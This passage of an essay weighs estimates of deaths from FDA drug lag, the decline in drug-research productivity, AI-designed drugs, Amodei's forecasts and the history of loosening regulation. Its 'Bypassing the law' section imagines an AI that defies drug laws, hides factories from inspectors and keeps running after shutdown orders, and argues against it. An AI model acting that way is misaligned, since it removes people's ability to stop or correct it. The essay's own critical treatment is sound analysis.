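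The best-known global estimate comes from Immunization Economics' *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), which models a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. In the model, fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries, vaccines on that schedule would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021. Larger factories and stronger health systems would have raised the total to 11.01 million.

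Most of those 8.33 million deaths can't be blamed on regulators. Preventing them would have required companies to design, test, make and deliver a vaccine in 100 days, and most of the people saved would have lived in lower-middle-income countries, where supply was a large part of the problem. The modellers' narrow range of 7.70 to 8.68 million covers only the uncertainty within their model. Researchers disagree much more widely about how many lives the real vaccines saved. *COVID's death toll would have been 3 times worse without vaccines* (Gordon, 2022) reports an estimate of 14.4 million for roughly the first year, while a later calculation that ran to October 2024 gave about 2.5 million. If the lower figure is nearer the truth, the gain from an earlier vaccine is probably much smaller than the model implies.

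### What happened when reviews got faster

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months, and they credited the fees with about two thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002. The change allowed researchers to measure the effects of faster approval.

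*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that quicker access to drugs produced a gain of $14–31 billion. Less than two thirds went to patients, and the rest was profit for drug companies. At $100,000 for a year of life, one of the values the paper uses, the total gain equals 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The paper puts the harm from nine drugs withdrawn during the period at no more than about 56,000 years of life, so on these figures faster review was clearly worth it.

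The result depends heavily on one of the nine, the arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and which caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx in the reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA, but most harm from drugs is never reported there. Graham and colleagues had compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% of these were fatal, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 Americans. Each of them lost about 16 years of life, so the total loss was between 630,000 and a million years, at least twice the highest estimate of the years of life that faster reviews had saved.

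An FDA official protested that these were not real deaths but the output of a mathematical model. That is true, but so are nearly all the deaths that critics attribute to drug lag. A better objection is that a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, in which case the user fees added only some months of sales and accounted for only a small part of the deaths.

Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and other colleagues studied the deadlines for drug reviews. They found that reviewers approve many drugs just before the deadline, and that those drugs went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The obvious explanation is that reviewers were rushing. They may also leave the most doubtful drugs until last, so that the drugs approved near the deadline were riskier to begin with. Even then, the deadline forces reviewers to decide on the applications that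 most need more thought.

Defenders of faster approval prefer to count withdrawals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concedes that the agency withdrew more drugs after the reforms of the 1990s, but only because it had approved more, and the rate did not rise. Free the People's *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans* points out that most years had no withdrawals at all. These counts are somewhat reassuring, but they don't measure how many people each drug harmed. Vioxx counts as one withdrawal, and so does a drug that harmed a dozen people. Free the People also reports a finding by the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim that the FDA is more likely to change the safety labels of drugs it approved quickly. He considers the extra risk reasonable for promising drugs against serious diseases. Label changes show that doctors knew less about a drug at first,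 but they don't measure deaths, because a new warning may concern anything from a rash to fatal liver failure.

Faster approval can also let through drugs that don't work. Companies often win approval on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. According to UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking*, later studies have shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only about a third of these drugs. It is unclear whether the rest work, and the FDA rarely makes companies finish the studies that would find out. Vinay Prasad, the researcher behind some of these findings, calculated that surrogate endpoints save 11 months out of an average development time of seven and a half years. That time may matter a great deal to a dying patient if the drug works.

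### Strict for some diseases, lenient for others

Chance can make a useless drug pass a trial or a good one fail. Regulators usually want a useless drug to have at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, whose work Mulligan cites, weigh each kind of error by the harm it does and choose the threshold with the least expected harm. In their analysis, the right balance between speed and proof differs by disease.

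Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 drugs reach their final trials and half of them work. Trials that let through 2.5% of useless drugs typically miss 20% of good ones, so on average they would approve about one useless drug and miss 10 good ones. If researchers kept the trials the same size but let through 28% of useless drugs, they would miss about 1.3% of good ones. On average, they would then approve 14 useless drugs and miss less than one good one.

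For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, missing a good drug might be ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For hay fever, approving a drug with unknown side effects might be ten times as bad as missing one more remedy. In each case, we can give the lesser error a weight of 1 and the greater error a weight of 10.

| | Strict threshold (2.5%) | Lenient threshold (28%) |
|---|---|---|
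| Useless drugs approved, out of 50 | 1.25 | 14 |
| Good drugs missed, out of 50 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Total harm, pancreatic cancer | 101 | 21 |
| Total harm, hay fever | 22.5 | 141 |

The strict threshold does almost five times as much harm as the lenient one in pancreatic cancer, but in hay fever the lenient one does over six times as much harm as the strict one. A lenient threshold can also save time, because a trial about a quarter of the size would still catch 80% of the good drugs if researchers accepted the 28% risk.

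An agency that applies one standard to everything can therefore be too slow for some patients and too hasty for others. Asking whether the FDA is too cautious overall hides this. The weights are also value judgements. A patient with pancreatic cancer who dreads spending the last months of life on a useless and sickening drug might reasonably choose different weights.

### A drug that saves 10,000 lives a year

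Suppose the FDA makes patients wait two years for a final trial of a new drug, and the drug turns out to save 10,000 lives a year. Approving it without the trial would have saved 20,000 lives, but nobody knew before the trial that the drug worked.

Let p be the chance that the drug works. If it doesn't, suppose it kills H people a year through side effects or by displacing a better treatment. Selling it two years early then saves, on average,

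2 × [10,000p − (1 − p)H]

lives. The answer is positive only if p is greater than H / (10,000 + H). If a bad drug would kill 1,000 people a year, p has to exceed 9%. If it would kill 2,000, p has to exceed 17%.

*Drug Discovery*, an article by the consultancy Alacrita, gives figures that can stand in for p. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1 trials, 47 go on to phase 2, 13 to phase 3, and about 7 win approval. If approval is treated as a sign that a drug works, the chance that a drug works is 7% when it enters phase 1, 15% when it enters phase 2 and 54% when it enters phase 3.

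| When the drug goes on sale | Chance that it works | Lives saved if a bad drug kills 1,000 a year | Lives saved if a bad drug kills 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before phase 1 | 7% | −460 | −2,320 |
| Before phase 2 | 15% | +1,300 | −400 |
| Before phase 3 | 54% | +9,880 | +8,960 |
| After proof | 100% | +20,000 | +20,000 |

When critics talk about drug lag, they usually mean the case in the last row. They look back at a drug that succeeded and multiply the lives it saves each year by the years it took. Gieringer's method does this across all of medicine. Nobody adds up the lives saved by delaying the other 93 drugs, because those drugs never went on sale.

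The figures favor early sale because they are based on the assumption that somebody finds out after two years whether the drug works. But patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug. If a bad drug instead stays on the market for ten years before anyone notices, and kills 1,000 people a year, then early sale of a drug with a 15% chance of working gains 3,000 lives on average (from two extra years of a drug that works) and loses 8,500. At a 54% chance, early sale is still worthwhile, gaining 10,800 lives and losing 4,600.

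The assumed benefit is also very large. Few drugs save as many lives as timolol. For a drug that would save 500 lives a year, the harm from a failure matters much more, and even a 54% chance of success is not enough if a bad version would kill 1,000 people a year. However, Alacrita attributes only 30% of trial failures to safety problems and 45% to lack of efficacy. Many failed drugs would therefore have wasted patients' money and given them false hope, but killed no one unless they replaced a better treatment.

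### Totals in the hundreds of millions

A preprint claims that 102 million people died between 1962 and 2024 while waiting for drugs that the FDA later approved. It says companies take an average of 8.2 years after the first safety tests to prove that a drug works, and it treats all of those years as a delay imposed by the 1962 law.

Only about 140 million Americans died of any cause in that period, so the figure must be for the whole world. Gieringer's rates could produce a number of that size. He found that each year of delay causes 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths a decade. A delay of 8.2 years would therefore cause 1.9 to 3.9 million deaths over 6.2 decades. The world has had about 20 times as many people as the United States, and multiplying by 20 gives 38 to 77 million deaths, fairly close to the preprint's total.

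To reach that estimate, one has to assume that people in every country would get each new drug as soon as the FDA allowed it and use it as widely as Americans do. The FDA controls only the American market. British patients often got new drugs before Americans did in the years when the agency was slowest, and many people in poor countries wait for drugs because they can't afford them or have no doctor nearby. One also has to assume that nobody would run efficacy trials unless the law required them, and that skipping them would do no harm. By Alacrita's figures, a country that allowed every drug to be sold after phase 1 would have 47 drugs on the market for every 7 good ones.

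According to the preprint, keeping good drugs from patients does about 3,000 times as much harm as the law prevents by keeping out bad ones. Even the figures from Gieringer, who wanted to abolish mandatory approval, give a ratio of only 2 to 24.

It also predicts that the law will cause another 416 million deaths by postponing the end of disease by 8.2 years. That is about 51 million deaths for each year of delay, close to the roughly 55 million people who die each year from all causes. The prediction is true only if medicine will one day prevent nearly every death and efficacy trials have delayed that day by their full length. But researchers build on what they learn from trials. If doctors had spent 60 years prescribing drugs without learning which ones worked, the end of disease might well be further off.

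### A defensible range

Gieringer's method can give a rough estimate of how many deaths the FDA's review time causes today. The American population has grown from 200 million to about 340 million, so each year of delay would now cause between 5,000 and 13,000 deaths a year. Reviews of wholly new compounds take about 8 to 12 months when the agency meets its targets, so all review time would cause roughly 4,000 to 13,000 American deaths a year. Some of that time is necessary, so the number of avoidable deaths is smaller.

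Each avoidable year of trials would add another 5,000 to 13,000 deaths a year. Someone who believes that the rules add three needless years to development could therefore defend an estimate of 16,000 to 39,000 deaths a year. The top of that range is comparable to the number of deaths on American roads, but it is only about 1% of the roughly three million American deaths each year. A perfect drug regulator would therefore deliver very little of what people hope for from an AI that cures ageing.

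The deaths that review prevents by keeping dangerous drugs off the market must be subtracted from these totals. Vioxx killed perhaps 8,000 to 12,000 people a year while it was on sale, about as many as the highest estimate for review delay. If the FDA's caution prevents one drug like that every decade, it saves some 4,000 to 6,000 lives a year, and review may cause no net loss of life or even save lives. If its caution prevents only disasters of the kind Gieringer listed, nearly all of the deaths attributed to delay remain in the total. Nobody can say which is true, because there is no way to observe how many people a correctly rejected drug would have killed.

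Better data would narrow the range but not reduce it to one number. Drug loss leaves no record, and it could be larger than everything else in the calculation. Rare events also dominate the totals. Peltzman's data included no pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, in which delaying a vaccine by a few weeks can kill as many people as a year of ordinary drug lag. Similarly, one drug as harmful as Vioxx can undo the gains from years of faster reviews. Researchers also use different units. Gieringer counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 20, while Philipson and colleagues count years of life, and a regulator may look much deadlier on one measure than on the other.

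## Whether regulation is what slows medicine, and whether AI would get round it

AI can save people who would otherwise die waiting for new drugs only if it shortens the wait, and that depends on what causes the delay. If regulators are the main obstacle, better research will mostly leave more drugs waiting for approval. AI may help a great deal if the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to treat the remaining diseases, but in that case bureaucracy is not the reason to gamble on AI.

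Medicine may be slow for both reasons, and people such as Barnett want AI whatever the cause. The dilemma applies only to people who want AI because they think regulation slows medicine.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so a superintelligence could have saved only a few days of design work. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the rest of 2020.

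### Why new drugs cost so much more than they did

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs produced per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years, falling about a hundredfold in total. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the trend's nickname is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The decline in drug research stopped around 2010. The FDA has since approved about twice as many new drugs a year as the previously usual 20 to 30, but more of them treat rare diseases, so the average drug suits fewer patients.

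Research has become less productive outside medicine too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in several fields with the progress they made. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate that, across the whole American economy, research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

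For drugs, the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* finds that research effort has risen ninefold since 1970. New drugs per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five by 2014. A simple count gives a cure for leukaemia the same weight as another hay fever pill, so Bloom and colleagues also measured the years of life patients gained. For cancer, the result depends on how one measures research. Between 1975 and 2006, years of life saved per clinical trial publication fell by a factor of almost five, but years saved per publication of any kind fell by a factor of only 1.2.

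Regulation explains some of the decline in drug research productivity, but the timing of the decline does not match the regulatory changes well. The 1962 law could have caused a sudden drop, but not a fall that began earlier and lasted sixty years. Rules that only ever tightened could have caused a steady fall, but the FDA's reviews became much quicker after 1992 and productivity kept falling for almost two more decades. Research on making computer chips denser, which needs no drug regulator's approval, has also become less productive. Its productivity has fallen by about 7% a year, compared with 3.5% a year for drugs, though the two figures measure output differently.

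Clinical trials have become longer, although regulators now take less time to review new drugs. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports that drugs approved between 2005 and 2009 had spent an average of 6.4 years in clinical development, compared with a typical 9.1 years for projects under way between 2008 and 2012. The difficulties it lists include growing demands from regulators and insurers, and the complexity of trials in chronic disease. If regulation has slowed medicine, it has probably done so mainly by making trials longer.

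Scannell puts the most weight on the industry's past successes to explain the slowdown in drug development. When a patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the price and work just as well. Generics now fill over 90% of American prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. A company with a new antidepressant has to compete with cheap ones that already work. Companies therefore turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests are bad at predicting what will help people. Abolishing the FDA would not solve this, because insurers would still prefer the cheap drug.

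This also helps explain why better technology did not stop the decline. DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and computer-aided design all spread or became far cheaper between 1950 and 2010. But a company that tests a hundred times as many chemicals on a misleading animal model will mostly find more drugs that fail in people. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials, chosen using models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

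Researchers have also given up some productive methods. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as experimental material. Scannell thinks this may have yielded a great deal but would horrify people today. Ethical rules against it slow research, but few critics of the FDA want to repeal them.

Not everyone accepts that good ideas are scarce. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to Thiel, attributes whatever stagnation there is to institutions. Nobody has worked out how much of the decline each cause explains, but anyone who blames regulation alone has to explain why the same decline happened in computer chips.

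### Where the years go

The table below gives two estimates of how long each stage of drug development takes. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite the older one. The newer one uses trial and review times from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020, and keeps the older figures for discovery and laboratory work.

| Stage | Older estimate (years) | Newer estimate (years) |
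|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Review (older estimate runs to launch) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **16.0** |
| Total if discovery took no time | 9.0 (33% less) | 11.5 (28% less) |
| Total if review took no time | 12.0 (11% less) | 14.7 (8% less) |
| Total if trials took half as long | 10.3 (24% less) | 11.4 (29% less) |

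Instant drug discovery by AI would shorten the whole process by about 30%, and instant regulatory review by about 10%. On the newer figures, halving the length of trials would save slightly more time than instant discovery.

Trials take 9.2 of the 16 years, so whether regulation is what slows medicine depends largely on whether trials count as regulation or as research. If they count as regulation, it accounts for about two thirds of the wait, but faster discovery would not shorten that part. If they count as research, most of the wait is spent learning what drugs do in human bodies, and AI would have to find a quicker way to learn this.

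Better drugs would be a great benefit even if each took as long as before to reach patients. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance that a drug entering phase 1 will win approval at 6.7%. If every drug AI designed succeeded, companies could get about 15 times as many medicines from the same number of phase 1 trials. Each would also cost less to develop, because trials account for 63% of spending on a new drug and much of that goes on failures. This would help people who fall ill in 2045 much more than people who are already dying, because even a perfect candidate would still have to go through years of trials.

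### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The best-known example so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published results from 71 patients who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but those groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to check safety.

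Other results have been mixed. In May 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up had not confirmed early signs of benefit. That December, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, succeeded in phase 3. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulation, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. All three drugs went through ordinary human trials. They show that computers can help find drugs worth testing, but not that the trials can be shorter.

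American regulators have become more flexible about animal testing. In December 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before people. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and human tissue grown in laboratories. These changes affect the single year of laboratory work in the table, but they do not let a company substitute an AI's prediction for a human trial. For a few dangers, such as anthrax, the FDA does accept evidence from animals that a drug works, because infecting volunteers would be unethical.

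### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known case for expecting much more is *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of virtual biologists who design experiments, direct robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invent new methods, rather than a program that analyses data for biologists.

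Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that enough capable AI systems could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because many don't depend on one another. He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, since experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

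He agrees that bureaucracy slows trials needlessly, but argues that most of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a large study to tell a benefit that small from chance. There is sound mathematics behind this. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of the effect)²,

so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei's example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which won approval in nine months and in his view should have taken about two. He thinks a strikingly effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

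His forecast depends heavily on that year. On the newer figures in the table, a drug that AI invented on the first day of Amodei's decade would reach patients 11.5 years later, after the decade had ended. Accelerated approval typically saves about three years, which would cut the wait to about 8.5 years. That leaves time for only one attempt, and Amodei expects researchers to need a few.

Covid vaccines are also an unusually favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers needed only months to see whether vaccinated people caught it less often. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and more common, makes a more general objection in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients,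 ship supplies and wait for the disease to take its course.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, particularly in older women. Scientists have an excellent way to test drugs for it in rats, and almost 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. But good candidates aren't enough to make companies eager to develop more drugs, and only two remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

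Amodei could reply that a much better drug would need a much smaller trial. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. Researchers need about 5,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 40% of those fractures, but only about 700 for a drug that prevents 90%. They still have to wait three years, and they still need about 3,000 patients to rule out a side effect that strikes one in 1,000, however effective the drug is. Testing for such rare harms matters most for drugs that healthy people would take for decades, including any drug against ageing.

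Ageing is the hardest case for the one-year trial, because it can take decades to show that a drug makes people live longer. Researchers could instead look for a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in the blood that reliably predicts a longer life, and AI could help find one. But it took 12 years to get bone density recognised as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than a lack of scientific ability.

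AI may need better data before it can design the drugs Amodei hopes for. Most of today's systems learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Teslo argues that only more small, early trials in humans can fill this gap, so slow trials hold back AI as well as drugs. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, finds the same problem in the laboratory. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. Human cells divide only about once a day, so experiments on them take time however capable the researcher is. One London laboratory took six months to find that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. McCarty still finds Amodei's vision inspiring, and wants faster experiments so that AI has data to learn from.

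Asimov Press published both critiques, and on its website one reader replied to Teslo that today's slow trials hardly matter if AI is going to compress a century of science into a decade. The reader is right that a world with millions of artificial geniuses might run trials quite differently. But Amodei is trying to prove that AI will bring such rapid progress, so his defenders can't assume it will in order to dismiss slow trials as an obstacle.

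### AI inside the agency

AI could also speed up the regulator. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, appeals in *Engineering Faster Cures at the FDA* for $4 million to place 15 to 20 software engineers in the agency. They would connect its old databases, automate paperwork and build a system that flags anomalies so that reviewers need not read every page. Lonsdale stresses that none of this is "moon-shot science".

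Such tools may well be worth $4 million, but they could save at most the 1.3 years of review, and less if the delay comes from something other than reading. For example, a computer that summarised the file on genetically engineered insulin in an afternoon would not have made Henry Miller's supervisor less afraid to sign it.

AI can also match patients to trials and choose hospitals to run them, though Teslo expects only modest gains unless the rules change. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, reports a similar doubt about the American government's latest plan to speed up early trials. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of a company that uses AI in trials, welcomed the plan but warned that companies often design their trials badly. Faster review doesn't help if a trial is designed to answer the wrong question. AI might help companies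 design better trials, and it wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do so.

### Bypassing the law

Some ways of avoiding a slow regulator are legal. Amodei suggests that AI could help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In Australia, most early trials can already begin once an ethics committee approves them and researchers notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there can start giving patients drugs in about half the time it takes in the United States. But this approach requires a government that has changed its rules or is willing to, so it is a kind of reform.

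An AI that supplied drugs in defiance of every government would have to obtain money and factories, hide them from inspectors, and keep working after officials ordered its operators to switch it off. People control an AI system only if they can stop it when they disagree with it. A system that could do all this against their will would already have escaped control, even if every drug it made was excellent.

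In the 1980s, AIDS patients formed buyers' clubs to import drugs that the FDA had not approved. Many people now admire them, and someone might cite them to argue that breaking a bad law can be right. But the police could have arrested the organisers, and a harmful drug would have hurt mainly the members who chose to take it, whereas nobody could correct an unstoppable AI that mistook a good law for a bad one. It would also be hard to limit the AI's disobedience to drug law, because a system that overrides a regulator whenever it calculates that obeying would lead to deaths has the same reason to override an engineer who tries to shut it down.

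Suppose instead that the AI obeyed its owners perfectly and the owners chose to ignore the law. Nobody would control the owners, because a company powerful enough to defy every country's drug laws could defy other laws as well. The public would no longer be held back by a slow regulator, but it would be ruled by a company it could not remove.

### Whether specialised AI would be enough

If the aim is better medicine, developers could build AI for that purpose without building superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that researchers had worked on for decades without success. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, but he expects progress to speed up greatly only with AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does. Scannell thinks AI's effect on the drug industry's output will be modest in the near term, because AI has advanced most in areas such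 as chemistry, which rarely delay a new drug.

His diagnosis suggests that specialised AI would be better used to predict whether a drug will work in people before trials begin. Companies underinvest in this because, once early trials show that a new way of attacking a disease works, rivals can copy it without paying for the model that led to it. Governments could fund such models and the human data needed to train them. Progress would still be slow, since good data are expensive and take time to collect.

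The more of the delay is due to trials and regulators, the less superintelligence adds to what specialised tools can do. If such tools cut discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5, in line with Insilico's claim for rentosertib, a drug would take 13 years on the newer figures. A superintelligence that discovered drugs instantly would save only another 1.5 years, unless it could also shorten the trials. Someone who wants superintelligence because the FDA is slow would therefore be taking an enormous extra risk to save little more time than specialised tools would.

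Superintelligence would have a larger advantage over specialised AI if the remaining diseases are too hard for human scientists with good tools. Ageing may be one of these, because it involves many processes at once, and a system that could work on only one of them might never find a treatment. People who hope to end ageing therefore have a reason to think specialised AI is inadequate.

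## Whether over-cautious rules can be changed in time

Trials account for most of the wait for a new medicine, and governments write many of the rules that slow them down. People who have given up on reform think governments only ever tighten these rules. If they are right, there is no point in asking anyone to wait for reform. If governments sometimes relax the rules, it matters how long that takes and how much it achieves.

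### How the ratchet tightens

Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress explains the ratchet through the history of institutional review boards, or ethics boards. In his account, it happened roughly like this:

1. Researchers did terrible things. Some injected patients with cancer cells to see what would happen, and others gave hepatitis to children with mental disabilities.
2. From about 1974 ethics boards had to approve such research in advance. For almost 25 years they were sometimes annoying but mostly reasonable.
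3. A volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University died in spite of the review.
4. Under pressure from Congress, federal officials shut down every study at Johns Hopkins, and others at a dozen or so leading research centres, often over trivial infractions.
5. Universities resolved never to give an official grounds for complaint again. They hired administrators who had never done research, and these people took over from the doctors and clergy who had served on the boards part-time.

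Crawford dates the death to 1998, but the volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in June 2001. Officials had been suspending research at other universities since the late 1990s, so the crackdown began before the death he blames for it, though the rest of the pattern still fits.

Some of the boards' demands are absurd. One board wanted volunteers in a study of skin bacteria to read a warning about smallpox, which has been eradicated. Another wanted people having heart attacks to read and sign a four-page form. A doctor may choose between two standard treatments on a hunch, but may need a board's permission to record systematically which one works better. Crawford's source is Scott Alexander's review of a book by the physician Simon Whitney. Alexander estimates that the boards save a handful of people a year and kill 10,000 to 100,000. A range that wide is little more than a guess, and it has the same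 weakness as the estimates of drug lag.

Crawford blames this on the same one-sided incentives that make drug reviewers cautious, not on bad people. He sees something similar in large companies, and quotes a former Google employee who complained that a minor change to a minor product needed at least 15 approvals. But a company that becomes too cautious can lose its customers to a rival, while an agency has no rivals except in other countries.

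Lawsuits can tighten rules too. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major projects, and the first descriptions were less than ten typed pages long. Opponents of a project could sue if a description left something out, and each case an agency lost raised the standard for later descriptions. Descriptions finished between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586 pages without their appendices. Those finished in 2020 took 4.8 years on average.

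The rules for environmental review and for ethics boards have both since loosened a little. In 2023 Congress limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover. Federal departments began to revise the rules for ethics boards in 2011, but the new rules took effect more than seven years later, in 2019. They exempted more low-risk research and ended yearly re-approval for many studies.

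The FDA proposed in 2022 to require a single ethics board for most trials that run at more than one hospital. Drug companies would probably notice this change most, but the rule is still pending. Until it takes effect, a trial at 20 hospitals may face 20 boards that each demand their own amendments. Mondaq's *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer To Advance US Clinical Research Leadership* says that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add 13 months before an American trial enrols its first patient. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*, one chief executive said that central boards alone could save 6 to 12 months, though he runs a company that would benefit. A lawyer quoted in the same article doubted that hospitals would be eager to give up control over research on their own premises. The obstacle to this reform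 is institutions that like having a veto, rather than fear of scandal.

Crawford himself wonders why building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have avoided the ratchet. The ratchet looks like a strong tendency but not an inevitable one, and the history of drug approval shows some conditions under which it fails.

### Four attempts to loosen the rules

In the mid-1980s, people with AIDS often died within a couple of years of diagnosis. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci, who directed the government's research on infectious diseases, describes the system they faced. Trials had rigid criteria for who could join, patients could not get a drug outside a trial, and the FDA then took several years to approve it. Fauci thinks this system worked very well for other diseases but was wrong for AIDS, and that AIDS activists knew it was wrong.

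The FDA made its first concessions within about a year of the activist group ACT UP forming in March 1987, and the most important one took five years. In 1987 it set up formal ways for patients to obtain experimental drugs outside trials, which it had previously allowed only through informal programmes. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters, and within days it announced a faster route to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases. A "parallel track" for patients who could not join trials followed in 1990. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early or indirect sign of benefit and prove the benefit later.

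*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits the activists with speeding up approval by two or more years. The activists also won seats for patients on the bodies that made the decisions. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made HIV survivable, in 42 days. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half the next year. The drugs caused most of that fall, but many of the patients they saved would have died waiting for approval at the review speeds of the 1980s.

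According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, patients could use the parallel track only if they were ineligible for an ongoing trial, and only for drugs that had reached phase 2. These limits kept people in the trials. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* adds that early access did not necessarily give AIDS patients the best outcomes.

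Accelerated approval has lasted. Congress wrote it into law in 1997 and has amended it since. Its weakness is that companies promise to prove a drug's benefit later, but gain little by finishing the study once the drug is on sale. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the study be under way before approval. The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of studies due after a product goes on sale are behind schedule. If the FDA approves drugs early, it also has to check on them afterwards.

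User fees took much longer to arrive. Wardell was complaining of a drug lag in the early 1970s, but Congress did not let the FDA charge companies for reviews until 1992. The companies resisted until lawmakers assured them that the fees would add to the agency's public funding, not replace it. The FDA used the money to hire several hundred people, which helped cut average approval times by ten months. The fees paid for enough reviewers to read the evidence on time, and the law did not lower the standard of evidence. The arrangement lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, which it has done six times.

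Operation Warp Speed was the quickest of the four. The government announced it in May 2020, and the FDA authorised the first Covid vaccine that December. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Officials saved much of the time by paying for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that stocks would be ready when the results came in. They accepted that some of those doses might be thrown away. The trials were still large, with about 30,000 volunteers in Moderna's and over 40,000 in Pfizer's. Congress did not have to change the law, because it had given the FDA the necessary emergency power in 2004. But the approach ended with the emergency. The government has not tried anything similar for cancer or heart disease, and in August 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that both companies had made.

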